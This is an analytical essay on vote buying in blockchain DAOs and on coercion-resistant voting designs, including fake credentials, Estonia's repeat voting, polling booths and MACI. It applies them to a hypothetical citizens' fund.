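LobbyFi has also described Arbitrum as a "7-party plutocracy" that a vote market could open to others. Voting power was concentrated in early 2025, when the 16 largest delegates held about 190 million of the 364 million delegated votes. But LobbyFi got almost all its votes from one holder and sold them to one buyer at a time, so it transferred concentrated power without spreading it.

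### The case for public votes

Someone can oppose vote trading and still want votes to be public. Token holders who delegate their votes need to see how the delegate used them, or they can't tell when to choose someone else. Public votes also let them punish a delegate who sells votes, as in Dal Bó's argument for public voting by representatives.

Public totals also help members organise against an attack. In July 2024, a group of large token holders at Compound, another lending service, proposed moving about $24 million of the organisation's tokens into an investment product that the group ran. Delegates could see the votes accumulating and campaigned against the proposal, but it passed narrowly. The delay before the payment gave opponents time to bargain, and the group cancelled the transfer in exchange for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

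The Security Council election is better evidence for public votes, since delegates saw blockful's block of votes and outvoted it. They could not have done this in the committee election of April 2025, because encryption hid the running totals until voting closed. But a last-minute response requires some people to hold millions of votes in reserve, which is impossible when everyone has one vote.

Publicity also has drawbacks for voters. In *Perils of current DAO governance*, Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) argue that vote buying, vote selling and coercion are easy in these organisations, and that votes are either public from the start or secret only briefly. A small holder can't privately oppose a powerful employer or investor. Encrypting the votes may not help much where tokens are very unequally held, because individual choices can be worked out from the totals, as Breckenridge and colleagues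 showed.

### Why spreading votes widely may not protect them

Critics of vote trading say that it gives power to people who do not bear the consequences of using it. People usually defend token voting by arguing that a holder who makes bad decisions loses money when the token's price falls. If a decision made with the 19.3 million rented votes had lowered the price of ARB by 1 per cent, the owners of those tokens would have lost about $65,000, while the buyer of the votes would have lost nothing on them.

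An obvious remedy is to spread the tokens over many more people, but Fábrega and colleagues found that this can make systematic bribery easier. Their measure, *voting-bloc entropy*, treats voters whose interests closely match as a single bloc, even if they hold separate accounts. In one common version, the score depends on the share *p* of all votes that the largest bloc holds:

H = −log₂(p)

A score of 0 means one bloc holds all the votes, and each extra point means the largest bloc's share is half as big. If 100 people each hold 1 per cent of the votes and all have different interests, the score is about 6.6. If 60 of them always want the same thing, it falls to 0.7, although nobody's holding has changed.

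Suppose a hostile proposal would cost an organisation's members $10 million in total. A member who holds 51 per cent of the tokens would lose $5.1 million and can stop the proposal alone, so a buyer must offer her at least that much. If 1,000 members hold equal shares instead, each would lose $10,000. A member who thinks she has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the result expects to lose only $100 by voting for the proposal, so the buyer can get a majority of 501 votes for about $50,000.

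The bribes also lower the score from about 10, when all 1,000 members act separately, to 1, when 501 of them vote as the buyer wishes. The buyer alone then controls that decision, even though the organisation looked highly decentralised.

In practice, reaching 501 sellers is harder than reaching one, and somebody may report the offer. A legal marketplace removes much of this difficulty by recruiting the sellers, holding their votes and collecting the money in public. Allowing such a marketplace can therefore take away the main protection that widely spread power still has. *DAO Decentralization* (2024), an earlier version of the research, includes a working Dark DAO to show that large-scale bribery is realistic even without an open market.

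The measure is less useful for finding bought votes. Researchers can't observe people's interests directly, so Colebrander and Nave compared how accounts voted on 69 Arbitrum proposals. The largest group whose votes matched at least 80 per cent of the time held 8.5 per cent of the delegated votes, which gave a score of 3.55. But more than 80 per cent of voters agree on most proposals, so many of these accounts would vote alike without any deal. A block of votes that LobbyFi sells to a different buyer each time would also look independent.

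### Applying the evidence to one person, one vote

Some of the case for trading depends on ARB being property. Holders can sell the token, and delegates argue that a ban on renting out its votes would take away part of what they own. Ana can't resell her board vote. The fund gave it to her because she is an adult in the country, so a rule against selling it takes away nothing she paid for.

The losses also fall on different people. LobbyFi's largest supplier held tokens worth about $6 million, so that holder had a reason to withdraw the votes if LobbyFi sold them to someone dangerous. An ARB holder who dislikes the organisation's direction can sell and leave. If Ana sells her board vote, almost all of the expected harm falls on others, including the clinic's patients and the country's children, who have no part in the sale and can't easily leave.

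Paying for votes is also a poor way to measure how much people care when some have far more money than others. A wealthy developer may pay $20 without noticing, while a participant who is behind on her rent may sell a vote she cares about. The fund already has a better measure of how much people care, since Ana can put $600 into the clinic and $400 into the library. If its designers want passive participants to receive some income, they can give everyone cash without letting anyone buy control of the board.

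A marketplace like Hidden Hand for directed budgets would be even harder to justify, because the least useful projects can afford the largest kickbacks.

Arbitrum's compromise of confirming results that depend on bought votes would not work for the board election. In a secret ballot, officials couldn't identify the 40,001 bought votes to subtract them, as they can with one block of 19 million votes in a public tally. To regulate the trade, the fund would have to give up the secret ballot, which would give every participant a receipt. For a scheme with equal votes, the sounder choice is to prohibit vote trading and hide individual choices, even though some private deals will still happen.

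The fund can still be open where openness matters. Board members should vote in public, since they act for other people, and large decisions should take effect only after a delay that gives participants time to object. If the fund lets Ana delegate her board vote, it should publish how delegates vote but keep her choice of delegate secret, and limit how many people one delegate may represent. Without that limit, a buyer could pay one delegate who holds a million votes instead of paying participants individually.

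## Choosing a method: fake credentials, repeat voting or a polling booth

A fund that hides individual choices must also protect people who are told how to vote. Ana's brother-in-law may watch her use the app, or take her phone and use it himself. She could give him a fake credential whose votes don't count, vote again after he leaves to replace his choice, or vote in a booth that he can't enter. A booth guarantees that she is alone when she votes, but the other two methods require her to find at least some time alone herself.

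### Fake credentials

The best-known protocol of this kind comes from Juels and colleagues. Its ballots carry a hidden credential instead of a name. In the election of the fund's board, it would work as follows:

1. An official checks Ana's identity and gives her a credential, which is a long random number, over a channel that no coercer can tap. The official also encrypts the number and publishes the result beside her name on the voter roll.
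2. When her brother-in-law demands the credential, she makes up another random number and gives him that. He can't check it against the roll, because decrypting her entry takes a majority of the talliers.
3. Ana sends in a ballot through an anonymous channel. It contains her encrypted choice, her encrypted credential, and zero-knowledge proofs that she knows both and that her choice is on the list of candidates. Her brother-in-law sends in a ballot with the fake credential, and the ledger accepts it too.
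4. The talliers compare the encrypted credentials in pairs, using a test that reveals only whether two of them are the same. If a credential appears on several ballots, they keep one, for example the latest.
5. A series of servers shuffles the ballots and changes their encryption, so that nobody can match them to the ones people sent in. The servers do the same to the voter roll.
6. The talliers compare the credential on each ballot with those on the roll. They discard the ballots that match nobody and decrypt only the choices on the rest.

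Because the talliers shuffle the ballots before they discard the fakes, Ana's brother-in-law can't tell whether they discarded his. But he does learn how many fakes there were. If his were the only one, that number would expose her, so Juels and colleagues suggest that the authorities or outsiders add some invalid ballots.

The same secrecy makes honest mistakes hard to notice. If Ana mistypes her real credential, the app can't warn her, because the warning would also appear when her brother-in-law used the fake one. Juels and colleagues didn't give voters a way to check that the talliers had counted their ballots, and left that to later research. They also assumed that the registrar was honest. A dishonest one could keep Ana's real credential, hand her a fake and vote in her place.

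### Counting 4 million ballots

Comparing every pair among *n* ballots takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. For 4 million ballots, that is

4,000,000 × 3,999,999 / 2 ≈ 8 trillion

The talliers must then compare each ballot with up to ten million entries on the roll, which adds as many as 40 trillion comparisons. At a million comparisons a second, the count would take about a year and a half. Doubling the number of ballots would quadruple the comparisons needed to find duplicates. A saboteur could easily add ballots, because anyone can submit one with an invented random number. Juels and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol was practical only for small elections.

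Civitas, which Clarkson, Chong and Myers published in 2008, turned the protocol into working software. Several officials each issue part of a credential, so no single official can vote in Ana's place. But Civitas still compares ballots in pairs. After timing it on a machine with 128 processor cores, researchers estimated that it would take 1,768 years to count 1 million ballots.

Dividing the voters into groups shortens the count. With 4,000 groups of about 1,000 ballots and 2,500 names each, the 48 trillion comparisons fall to 12 billion, which would take a little over three hours at a million a second. But Ana's ballot is then mixed with about 1,000 others instead of 4 million, so her group's total reveals more about her.

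Getting the credential to Ana safely is also hard. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP*, point out that she can't bring a phone to the enrolment office, because a coercer could make her record the visit. Under Civitas, she would therefore have to collect the parts of her credential on paper from several officials, ideally at different offices.

Other researchers have proposed a smart card that uses the real or the fake credential depending on which PIN the voter enters. Krips and Willemson, in *On practical aspects of coercion-resistant remote voting systems*, asked a representative of Gemalto, which used to supply Estonia's identity cards, about such functions. They learned that card makers are reluctant to add features with so few uses. A coercer could also keep the card.

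### Printing real and fake credentials in a booth

TRIP replaces the several officials with one machine, which most voters don't have to trust. Ana shows her identity document, receives a ticket and enters a booth without her phone. Inside are a pen, a kiosk that can scan and print, and a supply of envelopes, each with its own random code.

To make her real credential, she scans the ticket, and the kiosk prints a symbol and a code on a strip of paper. She picks any envelope with the same symbol and scans it. The kiosk then prints two more codes. She puts the strip in the envelope and marks it with the pen so she will recognise it.

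To make a fake credential, a voter scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints the whole strip at once. She can make as many fakes as she has time for. If her brother-in-law demands the real credential and three fakes, she can give him four fakes.

On the way out, the voter shows an official any one of her credentials. Later she scans the real one with a device she trusts, and can then use that credential in several elections.

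The order of the steps matters because the kiosk has to prove that the real credential belongs to Ana's entry on the public roll. A simplified version of the proof uses the same arithmetic as the earlier encryption example, in which only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. Suppose the secret number 3 links the real credential to the roll. The roll then shows 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23.

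- For the real credential, the kiosk picks 8 and prints 5⁸, which leaves 16. Ana's envelope supplies the number 2. The kiosk works out 8 − 2 × 3 and prints the answer, 2. Her phone later checks that 5² × 10² leaves 16.
- For a fake, no such secret number exists, but the kiosk scans the 2 before it prints anything. It picks the answer 4, works out that 5⁴ × 10² leaves 9, and prints 9 as the first number and 4 as the last. The phone's check succeeds again, although the kiosk never used a secret number.

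Both strips pass the check, so a buyer can't tell them apart. Ana knows which one is real because she saw the kiosk print its first number before she chose an envelope. She doesn't need to understand the arithmetic, but she does need to notice if a dishonest kiosk asks for the envelope before printing that number.

A 2025 version of *TRIP* by Merino, Colombo and colleagues makes the scheme part of Votegral, a complete online voting system. Votegral accepts only ballots with credentials from a kiosk, so outsiders can't flood it with ballots that use invented credentials. It finds the ballots cast with the kiosk's fake credentials without comparing ballots in pairs. In tests, it counted 1 million ballots in about 14 hours. At that rate, 4 million would take a little over two days.

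Ana still has to hide the real credential on her way home, lie convincingly and find a device that nobody monitors. If her brother-in-law is waiting outside to search her, she can delegate her vote inside the booth, for example to a political party, and leave with only fake credentials, but she then has to trust the kiosk. The system also fails if her brother-in-law has an accomplice who controls the kiosk.

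If a coercer gets hold of a voter's real credential, she can enrol again and cancel it. But in the 2022 design, the ledger records the time of each enrolment next to the voter's identifier, so he may notice.

### How well people coped with fake credentials

Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, tested TRIP on 150 people whom they recruited in a suburban park in Boston. Participants watched a short video, made their credentials at a kiosk, then activated one on a phone and cast a mock vote. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups of 30:

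- One group used only real credentials.
- Two groups could also make fakes, and one of these saw a video that warned about rigged kiosks.
- Two more groups could make fakes but used a kiosk that secretly issued a fake as the real credential. Again, one of them saw the warning.

Ninety-five per cent of participants made their credentials without help, and 87 per cent also activated them without help. Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, 96 per cent seemed to understand them and 92 people made at least one.

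Nine of those 92 failed to vote with their real credential, although the researchers had told them to. One had thrown it away by mistake. The other eight had marked their envelopes distinctly, and the researchers couldn't establish what went wrong. A few participants hid their credentials under the table, so some may have treated the researcher as the coercer. Counting these errors, 83 per cent completed the process correctly.

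Nine people out of 120 is 7.5 per cent. At that rate, 300,000 of the 4 million voters in the board election would lose their votes without being told, far more than the 40,001 votes that a buyer needs. If the losses fell evenly on both sides, they would do less harm than bought votes, because the leading slate's margin would shrink only from 80,000 votes to 74,000. But the result would change if the leading slate's supporters lost a little over 11 per cent of their votes and the others lost 7.5 per cent. The study found no significant difference in errors between age groups, but it was too small to rule out a gap of that size.

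Participants did much worse in an earlier test, a 2018 study of a related system called CIVIS. Krips and Willemson report that more than 90 per cent of participants did not understand what casting a fake vote did, and that participants disliked not knowing whether the vote they had submitted was real. The Boston participants had a video of about six minutes and quizzes on the kiosk, which may explain much of the difference. The fund would therefore have to include instruction in its costs.

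The warning about rigged kiosks also raised the share of people who reported a rigged kiosk to the researcher after using one, from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. Even a 10 per cent reporting rate would make large-scale fraud risky, because the chance that none of 50 voters reports a rigged kiosk is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Reports only help if officials investigate them instead of assuming that the voter was confused.

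The study did not test people under real threat. Each session lasted about 35 minutes, so it also could not show whether people can keep their credentials apart for years. A person who lives with a coercer may have to hide a second phone, or an app on her own phone, from one election to the next. *Votegral* (Merino, 2025), a thesis by the system's lead designer, describes the evidence on whether people can use fake credentials as still limited.

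### Replacing a vote in Estonia

In 2005, Estonia became the first country to use internet voting in a legally binding election, according to Barański, Biedermann and Ellul (2024), in *A Trust-Centric Approach To Quantifying Maturity and Security in Internet Voting Protocols*. By the parliamentary election of 2023, about half of all votes came in online. Estonia relies on repeat voting to protect people from coercion:

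1. The voter identifies herself with her state identity card or a mobile version of it. The voting software encrypts her choice and signs it with her key.
2. She can vote online again during the voting period, and only her latest online vote counts.
3. She can also vote on paper at a polling station, which cancels her online vote.

With repeat voting, voters have nothing to prepare and no fake secret to remember. Krips and Willemson note that most people find the method easy to understand. It also needs no new devices in Estonia, because Estonians already have ID cards.

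But the last vote counts, so a coercer only has to control that one. He can stay with the voter until voting closes, in person or on a video call. Under the rules Krips and Willemson described in 2019, online voting ended two hours before the polling stations closed on the last day of advance voting. This left a coerced voter time to replace her vote on paper. Estonia has since extended the paper option to election day. Paper voting doesn't help people who live far from a polling station, although they are among those who benefit most from voting online.

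The coercer can also keep her identity card and stop her from going out, which is easier for a relative than for a stranger. In the Boston study, 26 per cent of participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced pressure or vote buying. They named family members more often than employers, party workers or people in authority, and some described spouses who supervised their vote. A survey in one park can't show how common this is elsewhere, but it suggests that repeat voting may be weakest against the people most likely to apply pressure.

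Repeat voting also lets an attacker override a vote that was cast freely. If Ana votes on Monday and her brother-in-law takes her card on Tuesday, he can replace her vote with his own. With fake credentials, he would need to find her real credential to do this.

The number of replaced votes is a poor measure of how much coercion repeat voting prevents. Some people vote again because they have changed their minds or want to test the system. A victim whose coercer keeps her card doesn't vote again. Outsiders also can't fully verify the count. A public list of replaced votes would help them, but it would show a coercer that someone had replaced the vote he ordered.

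Repeat voting may face legal objections too. Shortly before Estonia's first online election, the president asked the Supreme Court to review repeat voting, arguing that it gave online voters an unfair advantage because paper voters could not change their votes. The court disagreed. Krips and Willemson think other countries could also adapt their laws, although courts there may take a different view.

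### The case for a polling booth

In a booth, Ana doesn't have to deceive anyone, hide anything or remember which credential is real. Officials make everyone enter alone, so her privacy doesn't look suspicious, whereas an app can't keep her brother-in-law out of the kitchen while she votes at home.

Even Merino and colleagues, who designed Votegral, accept much of this argument. They write that computers are not yet safe for popular voting, according to "the overwhelming consensus of today's experts", and that in-person voting with paper ballots remains the accepted best practice. Barański and colleagues report that most countries have not taken internet voting beyond trials, with Estonia and Switzerland as exceptions. The Swiss system lets voters verify their votes but doesn't protect them against coercion.

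Even with a booth, voters can film themselves voting, and a coercer can check whether someone obeyed an order to stay at home. Fake credentials protect better against that order, because the ballots are anonymous and the voter can send one from anywhere.

The main objection to booths is that some people can't get to one. Merino and colleagues mention citizens abroad, soldiers on deployment and people who face long queues or intimidation near polling places. Many of them can only vote by post or not at all. A relative can watch someone fill in a postal ballot as easily as he can watch her use an app. Party workers in the United States have collected postal ballots and "helped" to complete them. Voters with ordinary postal ballots have no fake credential to deceive such people with, so a good online system might protect them better.

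The Boston participants seemed to agree. On a scale from −3 to 3, those who had learned about fake credentials rated their trust in the system at 1.25 on average, compared with 1.38 for hand-marked paper ballots at a polling station and 0.72 for postal voting. But trust is a poor measure of security. They gave their highest rating, 1.68, to polling-station machines that print a completed ballot. In another study, when such machines changed voters' choices, only 6.6 per cent of voters reported it.

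TRIP still requires voters to enrol in person, but only once every few years and at a time that suits them. The equipment can run on batteries, so officials could also take it to care homes or remote villages.

Researchers still disagree about how to weigh these risks. *Trustworthy Evidence-Based Elections*, by Benaloh, Rønne and Volkamer, summarises the talks and discussions of 41 specialists who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in October 2025, without taking a common position for or against online voting. Audhild Høgåsen of Swiss Post asked the others whether they would accept coercion-resistance if it might leave some voters unable to vote, which the errors in the Boston study suggest could happen.

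Oksana Kulyk, who studies how voters use such systems, concluded at the seminar that some methods could become usable but needed more research. A working group there on coercion said the available methods help people who can get away from the coercer for a time, but people who never can may at best be able to cancel their vote. The group added that testing any solution under realistic stress is exceptionally hard.

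### Choosing for the example fund

| | Fake credentials from a kiosk | Repeat voting with a paper option | Polling booth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Kiosks, staff and instruction | Some polling places for paper votes | Polling places and staff for every vote |
| Burden on Ana | Enrols in person every few years, hides the real credential and may have to lie | Finds time alone after the coercer's last visit | Travels and queues for every vote |
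| He watches her vote at home | She uses a fake and votes for real at another time | She votes again later | He can't watch |
| He keeps her phone or card | Fails unless her real credential is on another device | Fails unless she can still vote on paper | She needs another way to identify herself if he has her card |
| He watches until voting closes | She is safe if she has already voted with her real credential | Fails | She is safe if she can get to the booth |
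| He orders her not to vote | She can vote secretly | She can vote secretly if nobody publishes who voted | He can see whether she goes |
| She wants to sell her vote | She can't prove that a credential is real, but may hand over the real one anyway | She can lend the buyer her card until voting closes | She has no proof unless she records herself |

The number of booths depends mostly on how many people need one on the same day. Suppose all ten million adults enrol, credentials last five years and enrolment takes ten minutes at a kiosk. Two million people then enrol each year. A kiosk that serves 48 people a day on 250 days a year handles 12,000 of them, so the fund needs about 170 kiosks. If four million people vote in booths on one 12-hour day and take five minutes each, the fund needs about 28,000 booths. But a voting booth can be little more than a table with a cardboard screen, whereas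 a kiosk needs secure software, maintenance and regular inspection.

The polling booth is the best choice for the board election, because control of $10 billion a year is worth a great deal to a vote buyer, the winner's lead may be small, and fake credentials could silently remove hundreds of thousands of honest votes. If the country already holds national elections, the fund can add a ballot paper for its board and avoid most of the extra cost.

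People who can't attend could vote online with credentials from a kiosk. Keeping the number of online voters small would limit the damage from coercion. If 200,000 people vote online and the lead is 80,000 votes, a buyer who can only reach online voters has to switch one in five of them. If all 4 million vote online, the buyer has to switch only one in a hundred.

The directed budget is a harder case. Ana divides $1,000 among projects every year and may want time to read about them, so an app suits her better than a polling booth. Fake credentials would help her against her brother-in-law, because a choice she makes with a fake credential moves no money, and he can't detect this from the totals if the projects are large.

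Fake credentials give much less protection against the clinic's director, because he still profits from paying $100 kickbacks if more than one seller in ten gives him a real credential. The experiment in the Philippines suggests that many sellers would do so even though he couldn't check. The fund therefore also has to monitor the recipients of the money.

If the fund can't afford kiosks, repeat voting with a paper option is better than a single final choice in the app. The fund's offices should keep accepting paper replacements for at least a day after the app closes, and let people identify themselves there without their phones. But the fund should not simply add repeat voting to Juels and colleagues' original protocol. In that protocol, the talliers remove duplicates before the shuffle, so a coercer who had used Ana's real credential could see that a later ballot had replaced his.

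Offering several ways to vote creates a risk. Carsten Schürmann, a voting researcher, argued at Dagstuhl that politicians, activists or foreign governments can turn one voting method into a political issue and damage trust in the whole election. For example, the losing slate might accept the paper votes and reject the online ones. The fund should therefore decide before the election who may vote online and what evidence would justify a new vote.

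## Choosing a method: MACI and other private voting on blockchains

A blockchain would give the fund a record of choices that nobody can change unnoticed, but the fund would have to stop buyers from using that record as a receipt. In 2019, Buterin proposed a solution in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, or MACI. Participants post encrypted votes on a blockchain and can secretly make their own votes invalid, so a buyer who sees a genuine vote can't tell whether it will count. A single *coordinator* decrypts the votes and has to prove that the tally is correct.

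PSE turned the idea into software, which has reached version 3.

### From sign-up to result

1. **Sign-up.** Each participant creates a key pair and registers the public key with a smart contract. The contract first checks that she is entitled to take part, for example through her passport.
2. **Joining a poll.** For each vote, she registers a fresh key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that she owns one of the keys from step 1, but not which one. She also submits a number computed from her original private key. It would be the same if she tried to join twice, so the contract can refuse the second attempt.
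3. **Voting.** She writes a command with her choice, its weight and a sequence number, and signs it. She then encrypts it so that only she and the coordinator can read it. She can post the resulting message from any blockchain account.
4. **Recording.** The contract keeps a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of all the messages so far and updates it with each new one. If anyone dropped a message or changed the order, the final fingerprint would not match.
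5. **Counting.** After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages, rejects the invalid ones and adds up the rest.
6. **Proof.** The coordinator publishes the totals with zero-knowledge proofs that it processed every recorded message by the rules. A smart contract checks the proofs.

Participants can split their voting weight between options, so Ana could put 60 per cent of her budget into the clinic and 40 per cent into the library.

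### One bribe, message by message

Suppose Alice, another participant, wants to give her $1,000 to the library. The clinic's director offers her $100 to give it to the clinic and asks for proof. Charbonnet, in *A Technical Introduction to MACI 1.0*, explains how a voter could deceive him:

1. Alice signs up with key 1.
2. She posts a message that chooses the library and replaces key 1 with key 2. She signs it with key 1.
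3. She posts a second message that chooses the clinic, also signed with key 1.
4. She shows the director what the second message contains. He can check that it matches a message on the blockchain and that the signature belongs to the key she signed up with.
5. After voting closes, the coordinator opens the first message. Key 1 is still Alice's key, so the coordinator records her choice of the library and switches her to key 2.
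6. The coordinator opens the second message and ignores it, because Alice's messages now need a signature from key 2.

The director has seen a real message with a real signature. To detect the trick, he would have to know whether an earlier message had replaced key 1. He can't read the other messages, and Alice may have posted the key change from another account. The coordinator's proof covers all the messages without revealing which ones the coordinator ignored.

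Someone replying to Buterin's post found a gap in this defence. If Alice's two messages are the first on the list, she cannot have changed her key earlier. She can vote for the clinic, replace her key with one nobody holds, and show the director both messages as proof that her choice is final. Buterin answered that everyone's software could switch keys as soon as voting opened, so no seller could count on being first.

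PSE's software does not follow this example, however. ctrlc03 (2025), a pseudonymous developer who led the MACI team, explains in *MACI research problems* that the coordinator processes messages in reverse order, so key changes are not really implemented as Buterin described them. The documentation for version 3, PSE's *MACI Process Messages Circuit*, also specifies reverse order.

Alice's trick can fail when the coordinator processes messages in reverse order. The coordinator reaches the clinic message first, while key 1 is still her key. The first message it accepts from her must have sequence number 1. If the director insisted on that number, the coordinator counts her vote for the clinic. It then rejects her library message, which also has number 1, because it expects number 2. The clinic gets her $1,000, while Alice thinks she has fooled the director.

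To deceive the buyer under these rules, the seller has to post the library vote after the clinic vote. MACI's protection then resembles repeat voting in Estonia, and it fails in the same way if the buyer watches her until voting closes. The gap also moves from the start of the list to the end, because a seller who posts the last message can prove that nothing replaced it. The fund could close this gap by posting a final batch itself, possibly including replacement votes that participants sent it privately.

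### What MACI guarantees, and who has to be honest

| Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Nobody can publish a false tally | The zero-knowledge proofs and the contract that checks them |
| Nobody can drop or alter a recorded vote | The blockchain and the same proofs |
| Each eligible person signs up only once | The identity check that the organiser chooses |
| Outsiders can't read votes | The encryption and an honest coordinator |
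| Voters can't prove their votes | An honest coordinator, and voters who control their own keys |
| A result appears | The coordinator |

A corrupt coordinator therefore can't move Alice's money from the library to the clinic. But it can read her final choice and tell the director, who then has a better receipt than any she could give him. It can also look at the result and refuse to publish it. If it loses its private key, the result can't be published either.

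Because of these powers, the choice of coordinator matters. If the fund's outgoing board chose the coordinator for its own re-election, it could ask the coordinator to withhold the result if it was losing. A vote buyer would have to corrupt only the coordinator to check all 40,001 votes he had paid for.

The proofs also don't ensure that faulty software can finish a count. In *ETHDam(n)*, ctrlc03 describes a funding round whose contract didn't check that public keys were valid. One malformed key, which turned out to be self-inflicted, "broke everything".

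### When the buyer holds the key from the start

Alice can't override a vote if the director created the key pair himself and gave her only the public half to register. He doesn't need a receipt, because he casts the vote himself.

If both of them have the private key, the outcome depends on how the coordinator processes messages. *MACI v3 Design Proposal* compares the possibilities:

- **Forward order with key changes.** The director can write a smart contract that signs Alice up and replaces her key with his in a single transaction. She is then locked out.
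- **Forward order without key changes.** Each of them has to guess the next sequence number. If Alice has already sent four messages and the director sends ten, numbered 1 to 10, the coordinator ignores his first four but may accept the other six.
- **Reverse order.** Whoever posts last wins. The director has the advantage if he can spend more on transaction fees.

The proposal recommended forward order without key changes. None of the three arrangements helps someone who no longer has a copy of her key.

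Buterin's original design required a deposit to discourage people from sharing keys. Anyone who could sign with Alice's private key could take her deposit and have her account removed. If the deposit were $500, she would be foolish to lend her key for $100. But a coercer who forced her to hand over the key could take the deposit too, and poorer participants might not be able to afford one. A reply to the proposal pointed out that the deposit could also create a receipt. If Alice publicly withdrew it with her original key after the vote, she would show the buyer that she had never replaced that key.

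Version 3 relies on a different incentive. Organisers used to set up a new MACI system for most votes, so a key was worth only one vote and its owner lost little by selling it. *MACI Aragon Plugin* (ctrlc03, Guilding and NicoSerranoP) and the team's earlier roadmap on the same blog describe a plan to let one sign-up serve many polls. A seller who gives away her main key would then also lose her later votes. This should deter sellers who care about future votes, but it makes theft worse. If Ana's brother-in-law takes her main key, he can cast her vote every year until the fund cancels the key.

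The fund therefore needs a way for people to cancel a stolen key in person and enrol again. It should also make sure participants create their keys in private at enrolment, as they would at a kiosk. Buterin's proposal assumed that whoever admits a key checks that its owner personally controls it, but this check is hard when the key is locked inside a device.

### Limiting what the coordinator learns

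In earlier versions of MACI, the coordinator could follow every key change from a participant's first key to her last, so it always knew whose vote it was reading. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposed letting a user deactivate her key and later receive a new one without the coordinator learning that both keys were hers. This required the user's device and the coordinator to calculate a proof together without seeing each other's secrets. DoraHacks' *light weight maci anonymization* (2022) describes an alternative by Kobi Gurkan that avoided the joint calculation but made the encryption more complicated. Aleksandar reports in *Anonymous Poll Joining* that the team built a version with new encryption, but that it was expensive to run.

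Joining each poll with a fresh key is the cheaper replacement. The coordinator still reads every vote, but it no longer knows which registered person owns each key. Someone who joins from her usual account, or when nobody else is joining, may still reveal her identity. Unusual voting weights can also identify people, although this wouldn't matter in a fund that gives everyone the same budget.

Fresh keys protect Alice from a curious coordinator but don't stop her from selling her vote. She can prove to the director which fresh key is hers, and a corrupt coordinator can tell him the final vote cast with that key.

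The version 3 proposal would also keep the decryption key from the coordinator until voting closes. Several *guardians*, such as rival political parties, would each hold a part of the key, and the coordinator would need all the parts. Ten guardians would make early decryption very hard. But if each had a 99 per cent chance of handing over its part, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. A party that expected to lose could also withhold its part. The proposal would let each guardian divide its part among its own members, which protects against accidents but not against a refusal by the whole party.

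The coordinator can still collude with a buyer who pays after the vote. Once the guardians have handed over their parts, the coordinator can open all the votes and tell the director which sellers deserve their $100. The proposal's claim that it is too late by then to collude with bribers is therefore wrong in this case. Buterin made this objection in 2019 to schemes that reveal votes later: "if the briber is a little more patient they're no good".

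A stronger solution is to prevent any single party from decrypting individual votes. Several servers could count the votes together without any of them seeing a readable ballot, or they could add up the encrypted votes and decrypt only the totals. ctrlc03 considers both approaches promising but was unsure in early 2025 how slow and complicated they would be. Simply appointing several coordinators would make it more likely that a result is published, since any one of them could publish it, but would also increase the number of people who could betray voters.

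*Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a scheme that hides even the totals. Five trustees compare the encrypted tally with the winning threshold and decrypt only the decision, and four of them together cannot learn the tally. A trial with 1,024 voters took 28.5 minutes from start to finish, mostly because of the proofs that accompany each ballot. The scheme could help a DAO whose exact totals would expose members with unusual holdings. Ana's fund could not use it for directed budgets, because the fund has to know how much to pay each project.

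### Costs, delegation and use

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. According to PSE, a batch of 89 MACI messages uses about 2.8 million gas, or roughly 31,500 per message. If a unit of gas costs a billionth of an ether, and an ether costs $2,595, the price in PSE's *Supported Networks*, each message costs about 8 cents. Two messages from each of ten million participants would then cost about $1.6 million. A fund of $10 billion could afford that, although sign-ups and proofs would add to the bill, and it would rise with the price of gas. PSE considers MACI too expensive to run on Ethereum itself but relatively cheap on networks such as Arbitrum.

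Computing power may be a bigger obstacle than fees. The coordinator has to decrypt every message and prove that it handled each one correctly, which ctrlc03 calls the system's bottleneck.

MACI also has no delegation. To let people delegate their board votes, the fund would have to add that feature itself, and the choice of delegate could become another receipt. Kite, an experimental system, hides who delegated to whom, but PSE notes that a coercer can demand the random numbers that prove the delegation.

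MACI has mostly been used in funding rounds for public projects, including rounds run through clr.fund and Gitcoin. By March 2025, its developers had seen interest there decline and had turned to DAOs. They built a plugin for Aragon, a company whose software many DAOs use to manage votes and money. Aragon announced that the plugin was ready to demonstrate but not yet a standard feature of its app, and the developers were still looking for DAOs to test it. In November 2025, PSE reported that it had not yet seen strong demand from DAOs for private voting.

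Aragon's announcement also claims that private voting makes vote buying "impossible" in grant programmes. PSE's *Welcome to MACI*, the documentation for MACI, claims only that MACI makes bribery less effective if the coordinator is honest. The plugin adds a risk because members register their voting keys from the accounts that hold their tokens, so a coordinator who reads a vote can see which account it belongs to.

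### Twelve systems compared

PSE wrote *State of Private Voting 2026* with the team behind Shutter, another voting system. It rates twelve systems, including four from these two teams. PSE names John Guilding and Nico Serrano, who both worked on MACI, among the authors. The paper rates MACI's maturity as high, even though its own entry for version 3 lists no deployment on a test or live network. But it also describes the coordinator's powers frankly, and it rates both of Shutter's systems as offering no protection against coercion.

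The ratings for coercion-resistance are:

- **Yes:** MACI, SIV, DAVINCI and Enclave.
- **Partial:** Incendia, in which voters can deny a coerced vote but can also build partial receipts.
- **No:** Freedom Tool, Semaphore, Shutter's two systems, Aragon and Aztec's joint prototype, Cicada and Kite.

PSE here calls a system coercion-resistant if voters can't give a coercer a verifiable receipt. This property is receipt-freeness, so a "yes" doesn't mean that the system protects people who are ordered to abstain or hand over their keys.

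Some widely used systems are rated "no". More than 850 DAOs have used Shutter's main product, which encrypts votes while voting is open, then reveals each vote and the account that cast it. This stops people from reacting to early totals, but a vote buyer can check the votes once voting ends. Shutter's newer version never decrypts individual votes, but voters can still prove what their encrypted ballots contain. A fund that buys a "private voting" product therefore has to check whether it hides votes from a vote buyer even when the voter cooperates with the buyer.

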